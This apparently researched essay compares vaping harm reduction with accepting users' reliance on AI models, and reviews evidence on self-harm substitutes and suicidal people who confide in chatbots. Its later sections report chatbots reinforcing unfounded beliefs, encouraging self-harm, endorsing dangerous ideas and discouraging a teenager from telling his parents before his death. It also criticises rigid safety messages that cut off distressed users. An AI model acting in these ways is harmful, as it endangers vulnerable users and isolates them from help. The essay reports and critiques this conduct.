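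Researchers disagree about whether vaping leads young people to smoke. Everaert and colleagues say that young vapers are three times more likely to start smoking, which they call a gateway effect. In *Obsolete tobacco control themes can be hazardous to public health*, Kozlowski and Abrams (2016) reply that teenagers who take one risk tend to take others, so many of these smokers would have started anyway. They add that smoking among American high-school students fell to record lows as vaping spread. This decline makes a very large gateway effect unlikely, but a smaller one could exist if vaping kept more teenagers away from cigarettes than it drew to them.

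Everaert and colleagues find that bans on flavoured e-cigarettes can reduce vaping, especially among young adults, but that in some American states there was a partial shift to cigarettes. The bans therefore probably took away some people's substitute for smoking. They still favour bans as a precaution to protect young people.

Forecasts of the overall effect depend heavily on what researchers assume about vaping as a gateway to smoking. In *Quantifying population-level health benefits*, Soneji, Sung and colleagues (2018) estimated that a single year of American e-cigarette use would lead to the loss of about 1.5 million years of life, even if vaping were only 5% as harmful as smoking. Most of the loss came from young people who went on to smoke, so assuming that vaping was more dangerous changed the total very little. Tobacco in Australia's *Potential positive impacts* describes models that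 instead estimate a net benefit. In one analysis, uptake would have to increase by more than 200% to cancel even a small effect on quitting.

### How much extra use would cancel the benefit?

Lynn Kozlowski and colleagues worked out a formula for the risk/use equilibrium mentioned earlier. *Ethical considerations of e-cigarette use for tobacco harm reduction* gives it as

*Y* = 100 / (100 − *X*)

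where *X* is the percentage reduction in harm per user and *Y* is the number of times by which use would have to multiply to restore the original total harm. If e-cigarettes do 5% of the harm of cigarettes, *X* is 95 and *Y* is 20. A country with a million smokers would need 20 million vapers, and no remaining smokers, to end up with the same total harm.

In practice only some smokers switch, so the same arithmetic is clearer for one person. If smoking does 100 units of harm and vaping does 5, a smoker who switches completely avoids 95 units, enough to offset the harm to 19 new vapers who would otherwise have used nothing.

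| Harm of vaping relative to smoking | Increase in use that restores the original harm | New vapers who cancel one complete switch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 times | 19 |
| 10% | 10 times | 9 |
| 20% | 5 times | 4 |
| 50% | 2 times | 1 |

A gateway effect would lower these numbers. If vaping does 5% of the harm of smoking, but one new vaper in 20 becomes a smoker as a result, the average harm per new vaper is 9.75 units. Fewer than ten new vapers would then cancel the benefit of one smoker switching to vaping.

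The 5% figure is uncertain. VCU News' *An often-made claim that e-cigarettes are 95% safer is not valid* reports that Eissenberg and co-authors argue the estimate cannot apply to current products even if it was right in 2013. Many newer devices have 10 to 20 times the power of most 2013 models, and more power exposes users to more nicotine and other toxicants.

Studies of disease also suggest a higher figure. Everaert and colleagues cite analyses in which people who vape had about 1.5 times the risk that non-smokers had of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting lung disease, and people who smoke had 3.5 times the risk. Vaping would then carry about a fifth of the added risk of smoking, and four new vapers would cancel the benefit of one smoker switching. But many vapers used to smoke, and the studies varied in how well they adjusted for this, so a fifth may well be too high. Our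 World in Data's *Vaping vs smoking health risks* concludes that vaping is clearly much less harmful than smoking, though not risk-free. The advice to a smoker deciding whether to switch is the same at 5% and 20%, but a government deciding how freely shops may sell e-cigarettes could reach a different answer if it takes four new vapers, rather than 19, to cancel one switch.

### Why sellers prefer switching to quitting

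The nicotine industry loses a customer when a smoker gives up nicotine, but not when the smoker switches to vaping. A company with a stake in both cigarettes and e-cigarettes can profit from people who use both. Altria, which owns the American maker of Marlboro, bought 35% of the e-cigarette company Juul Labs in 2018.

Tobacco companies have sold a supposedly safer product before. Kozlowski and Abrams recount how smokers turned to "light" cigarettes, which had low tar readings in government tests, and mistakenly believed they were less dangerous. Manufacturers had found ways to cheat the tests, and researchers took decades to establish that the cigarettes did not reduce harm by a worthwhile amount. This history helps explain why the California Tobacco Control Program's *Nicotine Maintenance and Its Role in Comprehensive Tobacco Control Programs* (2021) calls harm reduction a serious threat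 to public health and warns that the industry already uses the idea in its marketing.

The conflict of interest does not seem to explain the trial results. Of the 97 studies in the Cochrane review that reported their funding, 16 had industry support or authors with industry ties. Only one of these was among the nine trials comparing e-cigarettes with nicotine replacement, and excluding it made e-cigarettes look slightly better. The conflict matters more for whom companies advertise to and whether they ever encourage customers to stop.

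A company that earns money from chatbot use is in a similar position. If Ruth pays for a subscription or sees advertisements, the company benefits from her continued use whether or not she drinks less. The incentive is not identical, since a very heavy user on a flat monthly fee may cost more to serve than she pays. But the company still has a financial reason to describe reliance as harm reduction and to delay finding out whether it reduces harm. Accepting Ruth's reliance may still be right, but the company should not be the sole judge of whether it works.

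### Judging an assistant by the same standard

Hajek's trial measured success by whether people smoked, and recorded their vaping separately. A company that wanted to know whether its assistant helps people like Ruth would likewise have to count their evenings of heavy drinking. If Ruth chats every night and drinks as much as before, the assistant hasn't replaced any of her drinking. But partial success may help her more than it would help a smoker, because the largest health gains from e-cigarettes come from giving up cigarettes completely, while each evening Ruth stays sober removes that evening's risk of a drunken fall or car crash.

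The company would also have to look separately at users who had no risky behaviour to replace. If there are 1,000 such users for every user like Ruth, an average net harm of 0.03 units each would cancel the 30 units of harm Ruth avoids in the earlier example. Nobody has an equivalent of the 5% figure for chatbots, and with so many ordinary users, even a small error in such a figure could reverse the conclusion.

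An assistant has one advantage over an e-cigarette, which is that it can adapt to the person using it. A flavour ban applies equally to a teenager who has never smoked and to a former smoker who depends on the flavour to stay off cigarettes, but an assistant can respond differently to Ruth than to someone who is merely bored, provided Ruth has told it about the drinking.

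## Substitutes for self-harm

Self-harm is harder to replace than smoking. Most smokers want nicotine, so it is clear what a substitute has to supply, but people self-harm for different reasons, and one person's reasons can change from night to night. Self-harm means deliberately injuring or poisoning oneself, whatever the motive. Much of the research concerns a narrower category, non-suicidal self-injury, in which people damage their own bodies without intending to die.

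### Why people hurt themselves

People most often self-injure to relieve painful emotion. *A meta-analysis of the prevalence of different functions of non-suicidal self-injury*, by Taylor, Jomar and colleagues, combined 46 studies of more than 10,000 people. According to a summary by Leeds Beckett University, between 63% and 78% of those who self-injured did so to ease distress. Reasons involving other people, such as showing them how bad things are, were less common, at 33% to 56%. *The functions of nonsuicidal self-injury* gives a higher figure for emotional relief, more than 90%, and adds that at least half of people who self-injure do so partly to punish themselves. These figures overlap because people can give more than one reason.

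Interviews show more clearly how self-harm brings relief. For *A Qualitative Study of Understanding Reasons for Self-Harm in Adolescent Girls*, Miller, Redley and Wilkinson (2021) interviewed nine girls aged 14 to 17 who were patients of mental health services in Cambridge. Some said that physical pain distracted them from emotional pain. Others felt numb and wanted to feel something. One wanted to make visible a pain that nobody else could see. Some described self-harm as a way of staying alive, because it quietened thoughts of suicide. This last reason may be fairly common among severely ill teenagers. In *Anti-Suicide Function of Nonsuicidal Self-Injury in Female Inpatient Adolescents*, 18 of 56 girls (32.1%) said they hurt themselves to avoid a suicide attempt.

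A substitute has to serve the same function as the self-harm it replaces. A calming activity may help someone who is agitated but do nothing for someone who feels numb. Someone who believes she deserves to suffer may not want to feel better. Young women interviewed for *Exploring Support Preferences for Young Women Who Self-Harm* found alternatives helpful when these matched how they felt at the time, such as anxious and keyed up or depressed and flat. Badly matched suggestions made them feel that nobody understood the self-harm or took it seriously, so a poor suggestion can also damage trust.

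The same reasoning applies to treatment. In the University of Manchester's *Self injury more about coping than a cry for help*, Taylor suggests dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches people to manage intense emotions, for those who struggle to cope with their feelings, and compassion-focused therapy for those driven by shame and self-criticism.

### What patients say about substitutes

Some substitutes imitate the pain or appearance of an injury, some distract the person until the urge passes, and some involve contact with other people. Researchers sort and label these techniques differently, which makes their results hard to compare.

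Cliffe, Pitman and colleagues (2021), in *Harm minimisation for the management of self-harm*, searched the electronic records of a large London mental health service from 2008 to 2019. Of 22,736 patients who had self-harmed, 693 (3%) had notes describing harm minimisation, another name for harm reduction. These notes mentioned techniques 822 times. The researchers classed 427 of the mentions (51.9%) as substitution, which meant reproducing pain in a less damaging way or releasing frustration physically, and 70 (8.5%) as simulation, which imitates the process or look of an injury. Almost a quarter of the mentions were too vague to classify.

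The researchers judged from clinicians' notes that 638 of the 693 patients (92.1%) found harm minimisation helpful. That figure covers every technique, including wound care, so it doesn't show how many patients valued substitutes in particular. Clinicians may also have been readier to record that a technique worked if they had suggested it, and patients who tried something once and gave up may never have mentioned it. Even so, some notes described substitutes that had no effect or that escalated into self-harm. The researchers did not measure whether patients hurt themselves less.

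Young people whom researchers asked directly were less enthusiastic. *Walking a tightrope* (Gunnarsson and Moberg, 2025) found only seven empirical studies of harm reduction for self-harm, all from the UK, including the London records study. Another of the seven surveyed 758 young people who had self-harmed, and only 0.9% reported using harm reduction strategies. People interviewed for the same project called the strategies ineffective, of limited use, or another form of self-harm. Cliffe and colleagues cite a separate study of 126 young people in which about a third found harm minimisation helpful, a third found it unhelpful and a third were indifferent. Clinicians seem keener, as 84% of the 90 surveyed in one of the seven studies had recommended substitution.

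The girls in Cambridge had also tried what Miller and colleagues call "mechanical" distractors, and did not find them effective. Most of the techniques they named imitated pain or injury, so their experience is weak evidence about ordinary distractions such as music or a film. All nine felt less of an urge to hurt themselves when they were with people who understood, tolerated or accepted them. One girl would sit and talk with her mother until the urge faded, although she might still feel upset and alone. Another phoned her friends. She said her mother's acceptance was all she needed, even though her mother did not understand the self-harm.

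Selection could explain part of the difference between these girls and the London patients. Every girl had hurt herself in the previous six months and was still in treatment, so the interviews would have missed anyone who had tried a simple technique and stopped hurting herself. The London notes probably missed many people for whom the techniques failed.

A larger collection of first-hand accounts also suggests that relationships matter. *What helps people to reduce or stop self-harm?* (Brennan, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) analysed 546 quotations from 56 studies. Only 16 quotations were about substituting another action, and most of those actions were forms of self-care or small pleasures; few were painful. Another 31 quotations were about shifting attention elsewhere, and 91 were about changes in relationships and in the person's place among others. These counts don't measure how well anything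 worked, because the researchers in the original studies chose which quotations to print, but they do make it hard to argue that painful substitutes are central to recovery.

Other people can also cause the trouble. The Cambridge girls often hurt themselves after bullying or family arguments. One said that talking to her mother about self-harm usually led to an argument, and that she then hurt herself during the night. Some of the people Brennan and colleagues quote improved after leaving a damaging relationship or moving out of the family home. Advice to talk to family is therefore good for some people but could harm others.

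All of this evidence is weak. Most of it comes from small interview studies, surveys and clinical notes, and none of it shows that a substitute reduces self-harm. NICE, which writes clinical guidance for England, looked for studies comparing harm minimisation with no harm minimisation and found none that qualified (*Evidence review for harm minimisation strategies*, 2022).

### Why clinicians disagree

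Advocates of harm minimisation argue that making someone stop self-harming before they have another way to cope can increase their distress and lead to worse injuries. They also think that patients are more likely to keep talking to a clinician who does not demand that they stop. Some nurses on psychiatric wards that had adopted the approach told researchers that self-harm became less frequent and less severe. But these nurses may have favoured the approach from the start, and there was no comparison group.

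Critics worry that imitating an injury keeps self-harm in mind and may lead the person back to it. Some young people also fear that harm reduction could encourage more self-harm. Clinicians fear blame or legal action if a patient follows their advice and is seriously harmed. A company that builds an assistant has a similar fear, so it might make the assistant refuse to discuss self-harm at all.

The most heated part of the dispute is about whether health professionals should sometimes let patients injure themselves in a safe setting, not about substitutes. Gunnarsson and Moberg describe an exchange in which Sullivan argues for allowing this because prevention disregards patients' autonomy. Pickard and Pearce reply that helping a patient self-harm sanctions the behaviour and may suggest to the patient that they are not worth saving. Someone who agrees with Pickard and Pearce can still recommend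 a distraction or a phone call. The worry about rehearsal doesn't apply to these either, because they don't resemble self-harm.

The current English guidance takes roughly this position. NICE's *Recommendations* advise clinicians to consider harm minimisation only for people who are in ongoing care and cannot yet resist the urge to self-harm, and only as part of wider treatment, "not as a standalone intervention". The suggested techniques include distraction, coping strategies, self-care and looking after wounds. The guideline neither recommends nor opposes "safer" self-harm. This is more cautious than the 2011 guideline, which suggested considering less destructive methods, according to Cliffe and colleagues.

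The committee also decided against recommending techniques that imitate pain or injury. In its members' experience, people who self-harm tend not to find them useful, and the techniques can be reminders of self-harm or even count as self-harm. That experience conflicts with the 92% figure from London, but neither it nor the clinical notes can settle the question. NICE's *Rationale and impact* states that there was no evidence on harm minimisation, and the committee asked for research on whether it works.

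### A trial of the BlueIce app

Distraction and coping strategies have had a better test through a phone app called BlueIce. The app contains a mood diary, activities the user can personalise, exercises for getting through distress, a list of people to contact, and emergency numbers. Stallard, Whittle and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical effectiveness and safety of adding a self-harm prevention app*, randomly assigned 170 adolescents to usual specialist care, either alone or with BlueIce. Participants were 12 to 17 years old and had hurt themselves at least twice in the past year.

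| Outcome | Usual care plus BlueIce | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in self-harm score after 12 weeks | 7.1 | 5.5 |
| Average fall in self-harm score after six months | 8.5 | 8.3 |
| Escalations in self-harm, emergency visits and admissions over six months | 25 | 47 |
| Hospital admissions among these events | 6 | 17 |

Both groups improved, and the difference in self-harm scores was not statistically significant at either point. The researchers had hoped to detect a difference of 2 points. After 12 weeks, the confidence interval ran from 1.2 points in favour of usual care to 4.4 points in favour of BlueIce, so the trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit. The difference in escalations and hospital events is promising but not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.06). It deserves another trial, preferably one run by people other than the app's creator. He led this trial, though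 he does not profit from BlueIce.

Users were more positive. A companion paper, *Acceptability, use and safety of the BlueIce self-harm prevention app* (Stallard, Whittle and colleagues, 2024), reports interviews with 60 participants who had received the app. Of the 47 who had used it while thinking about self-harm, 36 said it had prevented at least one episode. This is compatible with the trial result, because BlueIce might have prevented an occasional episode without changing the average score much, or users may have credited it when an urge would have passed anyway. The same uncertainty applies if Sam says that a conversation stopped him from hurting himself.

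An app also helps only if the user is able and willing to open it. In an earlier uncontrolled study, *A Smartphone App (BlueIce) for Young People Who Self-Harm*, some users were at times too distressed to use the app. Three others declined it because they did not feel ready to stop self-harming.

### What an assistant can offer Sam

When Sam writes to an assistant instead of hurting himself, the conversation may distract him until the urge weakens. It may also give him some sense of company, and it does not imitate an injury. The assistant is available around midnight, when young people's hospital visits for self-harm peak. But researchers have hardly tested whether talking to a chatbot reduces self-harm. BlueIce is not a chatbot, and everyone in its trial also had specialist care. Company from a distance helped the girl who phoned her friends, but they were people who knew her.

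Whether talking to an assistant helps Sam probably depends largely on why he wants to hurt himself. If he wants relief from distress, talking may be enough. If he wants somebody to know how bad he feels, telling an assistant could ease the pressure while the people who might help him still don't know. If he wants to punish himself, an assistant that goes along with his harsh view of himself could make things worse. The assistant can ask what self-harm would do for him tonight, and ask again another time, since NICE advises clinicians to treat each episode in its own right.

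The guidance does not fully fit Sam's case, because it reserves harm minimisation for people in ongoing care and he has told nobody. The assistant should still let him talk to it instead of self-harming, even before he sees a professional, because refusing would leave him alone with the urge. The NICE committee worried about advice that might encourage self-harm or imply that recovery was hopeless, but it identified no risks in techniques that help people avoid or delay self-harm.

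The guidance gives the assistant good reason to steer Sam toward other support as well as accept his reliance on it. Once the urge has eased, it could help Sam think of one person who would listen without judging him, and check that this person isn't part of the problem. It could also help him write a safety plan, which NICE recommends developing with a professional. A plan lists warning signs, coping strategies, people to contact and emergency numbers. Sam should keep a copy outside the chat, in case he is too distressed to start a conversation.

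An assistant should not suggest substitutes for self-harm that rely on pain. No trial supports them, some patients report that their use escalates, and distraction and company are alternatives without that risk. A clinician who recommends one can examine the patient later and change the advice, but an assistant can't see an injury and may be talking to someone who has only thought about self-harm. Some patients say these substitutes help, so a blanket rule may withhold something useful from a few people. If a user mentions already using one, the assistant needn't scold them. It can ask whether the urges are getting stronger and help them find something that doesn't hurt.

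Some changes call for urgent human help, even if Sam would rather keep typing. If he has just hurt himself, the assistant should first find out whether he needs medical care. A serious wound or any overdose needs emergency help, even if he feels well. The NICE committee noted that people are most likely to self-harm again within two or three days of an episode, so that would be a particularly bad time for the assistant to cut him off.

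If Sam's urges are growing stronger, or he is hurting himself more often or more severely, he should see a mental health professional soon. NICE tells family doctors to prioritize referral when distress is rising or self-harm is increasing. Some of the Cambridge girls went on to more damaging injuries after smaller ones stopped bringing relief.

If Sam intends to kill himself, he needs a crisis line or emergency services immediately, and the assistant should keep talking to him while he makes contact. It should ask about suicide directly, because an urge to self-harm doesn't always mean someone wants to die. Miller and colleagues report that patients welcome a sympathetic question about suicide but dislike it when professionals assume they are suicidal. A reassuring answer doesn't prove Sam is safe. NICE tells clinicians not to use risk scales to predict suicide or to decide who gets treatment,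 so an assistant should not rate Sam as low-risk and stop mentioning other help.

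## People with suicidal thoughts who turn to chatbots

Suicidal thoughts range from wishing not to wake up, to actively thinking of killing oneself, to intending to do it soon. People tell chatbots about all of these. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to Varadarajan and colleagues. OpenAI counted 900 million weekly users in February 2026, so the same share would be about 1.35 million people a week.

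### What people wrote on Reddit

Before running their survey, Varadarajan and colleagues collected 3.3 million Reddit posts published in 33 communities between January 2023 and January 2026. They used software to pick out 2,008 that seemed to involve both AI use and severe distress, and studied 230 posts closely.

Some people turned to a chatbot at their worst moment and described it as the last stop before suicide. Others wanted to make sense of one event, such as whether a parent's behaviour had been abuse. A third group used it as a daily outlet, including one person who called the habit terrible but said it was keeping them alive.

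The posts show what kinds of experience people have, but not how common each one is. The software searched for posts similar to sample sentences, so it may have missed unusual experiences. Three researchers also labelled the same 100 posts, and their agreement was fairly low. They therefore turned the categories into survey questions.

### Why people in treatment still turn to AI

Of the 202 American adults in the survey, 51.5% had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, and 37.1% had actively thought of killing themselves. Most were already in treatment, and only 15.3% had received no professional care in the past year.

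That partly reflects who could take part. People qualified by reporting suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychiatric hospital care, or symptoms or treatment of a diagnosed condition, and 94.6% had a diagnosis. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, recruited 270 people from 29 countries who regularly used ChatGPT for emotional support, and only 12.6% were in therapy. So an assistant can't assume that a distressed user has a therapist, though a user with serious problems quite likely does. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, studied young Americans who ask chatbots for mental health advice. The Washington Times (2026) reports their estimate of about 8.2 million such users and adds that the practice was widespread even among those in formal care.

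In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, not wanting to burden or worry someone was the most common reason for using AI, and the one people most often named as their main reason (17.8%). Fear of being judged or misunderstood was the second most common reason (53.0%). Far fewer people said that professional help was too expensive (30.7%) or not available soon enough (29.2%). The questionnaire listed four reasons about other people and only two about access, so adding up the answers favours the first kind. But the fear of being a burden was about twice as common as either access problem alone.

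*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani and Nguyen, 2025) found the same fear, along with a lack of access to professionals, in accounts from 53 people who had used AI during a mental health crisis.

This fear resembles what psychologists call perceived burdensomeness, a person's belief that others would be better off without them. The interpersonal theory of suicide holds that people come to want to die when they have this belief and also feel they belong nowhere, and a meta-analysis has linked the belief to suicidal thoughts. The survey asked about something milder, not wanting to worry friends, which many people who have never been suicidal also feel. Its results therefore can't show that perceived burdensomeness leads people to use chatbots.

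A chatbot relieves the fear of burdening others for one evening because nobody has to lose sleep over the conversation. But a user who confides only in a chatbot never finds out whether a friend would have minded. Varadarajan and colleagues hypothesize that repeated use could sustain the fear in this way. They cite experiments by Zhao and Epley in which people underestimated how willing others were to help and overestimated the inconvenience. Those experiments did not involve suicidal crises or unsafe relationships.

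Chatbots don't seem to be most people's first choice. *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts* (Heo, McBride and colleagues, 2026) asked 58 people with significant depression or anxiety where they would go for help if they had suicidal thoughts. They were less inclined to use a chatbot than to approach friends and family or professionals. After adjustment for general willingness to seek help, people who were more inclined to use a chatbot were less inclined to turn to friends but more inclined to turn to a partner. The result for friends fits the idea that people use chatbots in place of friends. But the study was small, made many comparisons and asked about intentions, so both results are weak evidence.

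### Similar benefits and more harm

In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 74.8% of participants found AI helpful or relieving often or very often. Participants who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year reported about the same benefits as the others, but more of nearly every problem the survey measured. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium.

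| Problem | How much higher with past-year suicidal thoughts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful AI behaviour | 0.57 | 0.29 to 0.86 |
| Reliance on AI | 0.47 | 0.19 to 0.74 |
| Harmful or destabilising experiences | 0.42 | 0.13 to 0.72 |
| Attachment to a particular AI or persona | 0.35 | 0.08 to 0.64 |
| Judging oneself for using AI | 0.33 | 0.06 to 0.62 |
| Negative outcomes after conversations | 0.28 | 0.00 to 0.56 |

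The most common harmful AI behaviour was reinforcing an unfounded belief (46.0% of all participants), followed by encouraging or normalising something harmful (28.2%) and discouraging contact with other people (14.4%). Among people without active suicidal thoughts, 44.1% had experienced at least one of the three, compared with 66.7% of those with such thoughts and 19 of the 21 people who had been psychiatric inpatients in the past year.

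Heavier use doesn't explain this, because people who used AI more often were no more likely to report harmful behaviour. Perhaps people at higher risk bring up more dangerous subjects, and chatbots agree with them too readily. These people may also remember or interpret conversations differently when they are very low. The survey can't separate these explanations or show whether AI made anyone more suicidal.

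These users have more to gain from a substitute that works, because the harm it might prevent includes death. They also seem to face greater harm from the assistant itself. Knowing that someone is at high risk is therefore not enough to tell whether accepting their reliance will help them.

About one participant in six (16.3%) said that AI was their only source of mental health support. Of these roughly 33 people, 70% had had suicidal thoughts in the past year and 70% were not in care. They scored higher on reliance than other participants, although they were no more distressed and used AI no more often. Sam, who has told nobody about his self-harm, is like these participants, and advice to see a professional would at least be new to him.

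### What "see a professional" leaves out

If a user already has a therapist, advising them to see a professional suggests something they are already doing. The advice also doesn't address the fear of being a burden, and may make that fear worse if the user takes the advice as a sign that the chatbot is tired of them too.

For *It happened to be the perfect thing* (2024), Siddals, Torous and Coxon interviewed 19 people who used chatbots for their mental health. Most said safety messages had disrupted a conversation they valued, and an 18-year-old compared this to losing the last chance to talk to anyone. A 24-year-old with depression told a chatbot that she had already called a crisis line and that it had not helped. The chatbot kept recommending a professional while she pleaded with it to keep listening.

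The standard advice also doesn't address practical fears. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 21.3% of people were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and worried that being hospitalized would leave nobody to watch him. Another 27.7% thought their problem wasn't serious enough for professional help. An assistant could help either group more by asking what makes it hard to call and explaining what usually happens on a call than by giving a phone number.

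Assistants should still mention professional help. Among participants who had seen a chatbot suggest it, 80.3% said chatbots should do so and 1.7% said they should not. One person Siddals and colleagues interviewed said a chatbot encouraged them to talk to their therapist when things got too dark, and another became comfortable enough to start therapy after using one.

However, these suggestions had no detectable link with contacting a professional. Suggestions to contact friends, relatives or peers were more strongly linked even to that outcome. Varadarajan and colleagues can't explain the difference, and it may not hold up in another survey. Still, the difference supports trying something more specific than a referral.

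They propose that an assistant help the user choose someone safe and draft a short message asking whether that person has time to talk. This addresses the fear of being a burden, because the person can say no. For a user in therapy, the assistant can help prepare for the next session. One participant, who saw a therapist twice a week after a hospital stay, sorted out their thoughts with AI beforehand because they otherwise spent most of the session finding the main problem. The same participant also found it hard to stop using AI, so people can rely on it more than they want to even when it helps them.

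### Do people at higher risk want less escalation?

Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to imagine someone telling a chatbot that they were thinking about killing themselves and that part of them wanted to do it. Participants then ranked six replies, three of which offered crisis resources or an immediate connection to a human, while the other three started with conversation or questions. The favourite reply acknowledged the person and then showed standard crisis resources. Immediately connecting the person to a human divided opinion, with 21.8% ranking it first and 24.8% ranking it last.

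The researchers scored each participant by subtracting the average rank of the three resource replies from the average rank of the three conversational ones. A score of +3 means the participant preferred every resource reply to every conversational one, and zero means no overall preference. People without suicidal thoughts in the past year averaged +1.30, people with them averaged +0.54, and people with two or more markers of risk averaged +0.07.

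The wish for escalation fell as clinical severity rose, but even the highest-risk group was, on average, indifferent to it rather than opposed. The score also combines showing a phone number and transferring someone to a counsellor into one kind of reply, so it is weak evidence of how people feel about emergency services.

A clinician could object that wanting escalation less may itself be a symptom. Someone who believes that others would be better off without them has a reason to refuse a plan that involves other people. An assistant that deferred to this refusal would give the least help to the people who need it most. On this view, overriding the refusal is soft paternalism, because the illness has distorted the choice.

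Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), of the text-message crisis service Crisis Text Line, make a similar argument about young people in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*. They want young people to help design chatbot safety rules, but would not let young people's preferences decide the response when danger is imminent. They also cite studies that did not involve chatbots, which suggest that people use more help when someone gently challenges their reluctance and deals with whatever is stopping them. Nobody has tested whether a chatbot can do this.

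But people at higher risk may also know more about what escalation involves. Some have been in hospital, and some have called a crisis line that didn't help. They also weren't in the middle of a crisis when they answered the survey, although 43.1% of participants had been seriously distressed in the past month. Their answers could reflect experience, illness or both. While there is time to discuss outside help, it seems reasonable to let the user's preference guide how and how often an assistant raises it. If the user is about to act on suicidal thoughts, waiting for their agreement is too dangerous.

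### Users who say a chatbot kept them alive

The best-known evidence that chatbots prevent suicide comes from users of Replika, a companion app. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), Maples, Cerit and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who had used the app for more than a month. Thirty of them (3%) volunteered that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One said that Replika alone was responsible for their survival on at least one occasion.

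These accounts deserve serious attention, but they can't show that Replika prevented 30 suicide attempts. As an invented example, suppose 100 people each talk to a chatbot on a night when they fear they will attempt suicide, and 90 of them would have got through the night anyway. If the chatbot makes no difference, 90 still get through, and if a third of those 90 credit the chatbot, researchers hear 30 sincere accounts of a prevented attempt. They could hear the same number if the chatbot had prevented several attempts. Researchers could tell the two cases apart only by comparing these people with similar people who had no chatbot.

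The sample also leaves out people who had died and people who had given up on Replika within a month. But nobody asked the students directly about suicide, so others may have had similar experiences and not mentioned them. Maples and colleagues warn about selection bias and call for further study.

It is also unclear which part of Replika helped. When the students answered in late 2021, it mixed AI-generated replies with phrases that clinical psychologists had helped to write, and it referred users to crisis lines when they used words linked to suicide. The result is now mainly of historical interest because current assistants work very differently.

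Reports of harm have a similar bias in the opposite direction. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts that a support group had collected from people who believed AI had damaged their own or someone else's mental health. Eleven mentioned suicidal thoughts and four described a death by suicide. People came to the group because they wanted to report harm, and nobody verified their accounts. Comparing 30 lives apparently saved with four apparently lost would therefore be meaningless.

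Following people over time would give better evidence. Zuromski and colleagues suggest asking high-risk teenagers several times a day about their mood, their suicidal thoughts and which people or chatbots they have contacted. Such a study could show whether someone's suicidal thoughts eased after a chat, although they might have eased without it.

### Teenagers whom chatbots encouraged to harm themselves

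*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey by Hinduja and Patchin of 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17. Of those surveyed, 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. Younger teenagers reported both more often.

These percentages probably refer to users of conversational chatbots, not all teenagers. Gallagher's *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions* (2026) reports the survey's overall harm figure as a percentage of users, and Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* puts users at 60.2% of the sample. If the percentages do refer to users, about 9% of all the teenagers surveyed had seen a chatbot encourage self-harm. The researchers relied on what teenagers remembered, and "encouraged" could cover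 anything from an explicit instruction to a careless reply. Even if most of the reports were misunderstandings, the rest would be far too many.

*The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* tested ten therapy chatbots in simulated conversations with fictional teenagers who proposed bad ideas. Nine supported a depressed girl's wish to stay in her room for a month. Three supported her wish to join her AI friends in eternity, apparently missing that she might mean suicide. All ten opposed trying cocaine. The chatbots could recognise an obvious danger but often supported dangerous ideas that were phrased more gently.

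An assistant should never discourage a teenager from telling others about suicidal thoughts. This may be the worst error it can make, because it cuts off the people who could step in. Zuromski and colleagues recount the death of a 16-year-old in 2025 after a chatbot discouraged him from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts. If a young person says that home is unsafe, the assistant should help them find another adult they trust.

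### The professional case against chatbots as crisis resources

Varadarajan and colleagues report that the American Psychological Association has called general-purpose chatbots "unpredictable" in a crisis. They describe a wider professional view that AI may assist practitioners but should not deliver treatment independently or serve as a crisis resource. The main reason is that a chatbot can't take on a therapist's obligations to a suicidal patient or be held accountable for failing to meet them. For adolescents, the association also recommends healthy boundaries around simulated relationships and different AI products from those for adults.

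Research supports the charge that chatbots are unpredictable. Zuromski and colleagues find that they do best when the risk is obviously low or obviously high, and worse in between. In one study, chatbots responded inappropriately at least 20% of the time when users hinted at suicide by mentioning a misfortune and then asking for information that could help them carry out a plan. Another found that only 4% of replies to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based prevention advice. According to the review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, none of the 29 commercial chatbots in a further study gave an adequate crisis response. Newer models handle explicit statements better, but most of these tests used single invented messages, and real conversations may reveal the risk only gradually.

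Zuromski and colleagues also worry that a teenager who feels understood by a chatbot may put off telling a parent or a professional while the symptoms get worse. This is a serious objection to accepting a user's reliance without steering them toward other help, though nobody has measured how often such delays happen.

The professional case is a convincing argument against making a chatbot the crisis service, but a much weaker one for ending the conversation. Zuromski and colleagues say that handing over a phone number is not enough, and they cite interviews in which none of the adults whom chatbots had referred to a crisis line reported using it. The evidence for human services also has gaps. Text-based crisis lines reduce distress in the short term, but studies have not yet established that they reduce suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The experts whom Ajmani and Nguyen interviewed saw human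 connection as essential in a crisis, and the paper recommends building chatbots as a bridge to it. To serve that purpose, a chatbot has to stay in the conversation until the user has reached a person.

### Coping and immediate danger

A user who has suicidal thoughts but does not intend to act on them tonight may be coping, perhaps partly through the conversation. This user needs the assistant to keep listening and to ask what kind of help they want. If they are in treatment, the assistant should help them decide what to tell their therapist. If they are not, it should raise the possibility of treatment and ask what is keeping them from it. It can do this without pushing treatment in every message.

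The assistant should also be honest about its limits. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 87.6% of participants rated honesty about uncertainty and limitations as very or extremely important, and emotional warmth ranked last of seven qualities. Reliance was most strongly linked to chatbots acting like a human therapist, promising confidentiality and encouraging the user to keep talking. The survey can't show that these behaviours cause reliance, but an assistant can comfort someone without any of them.

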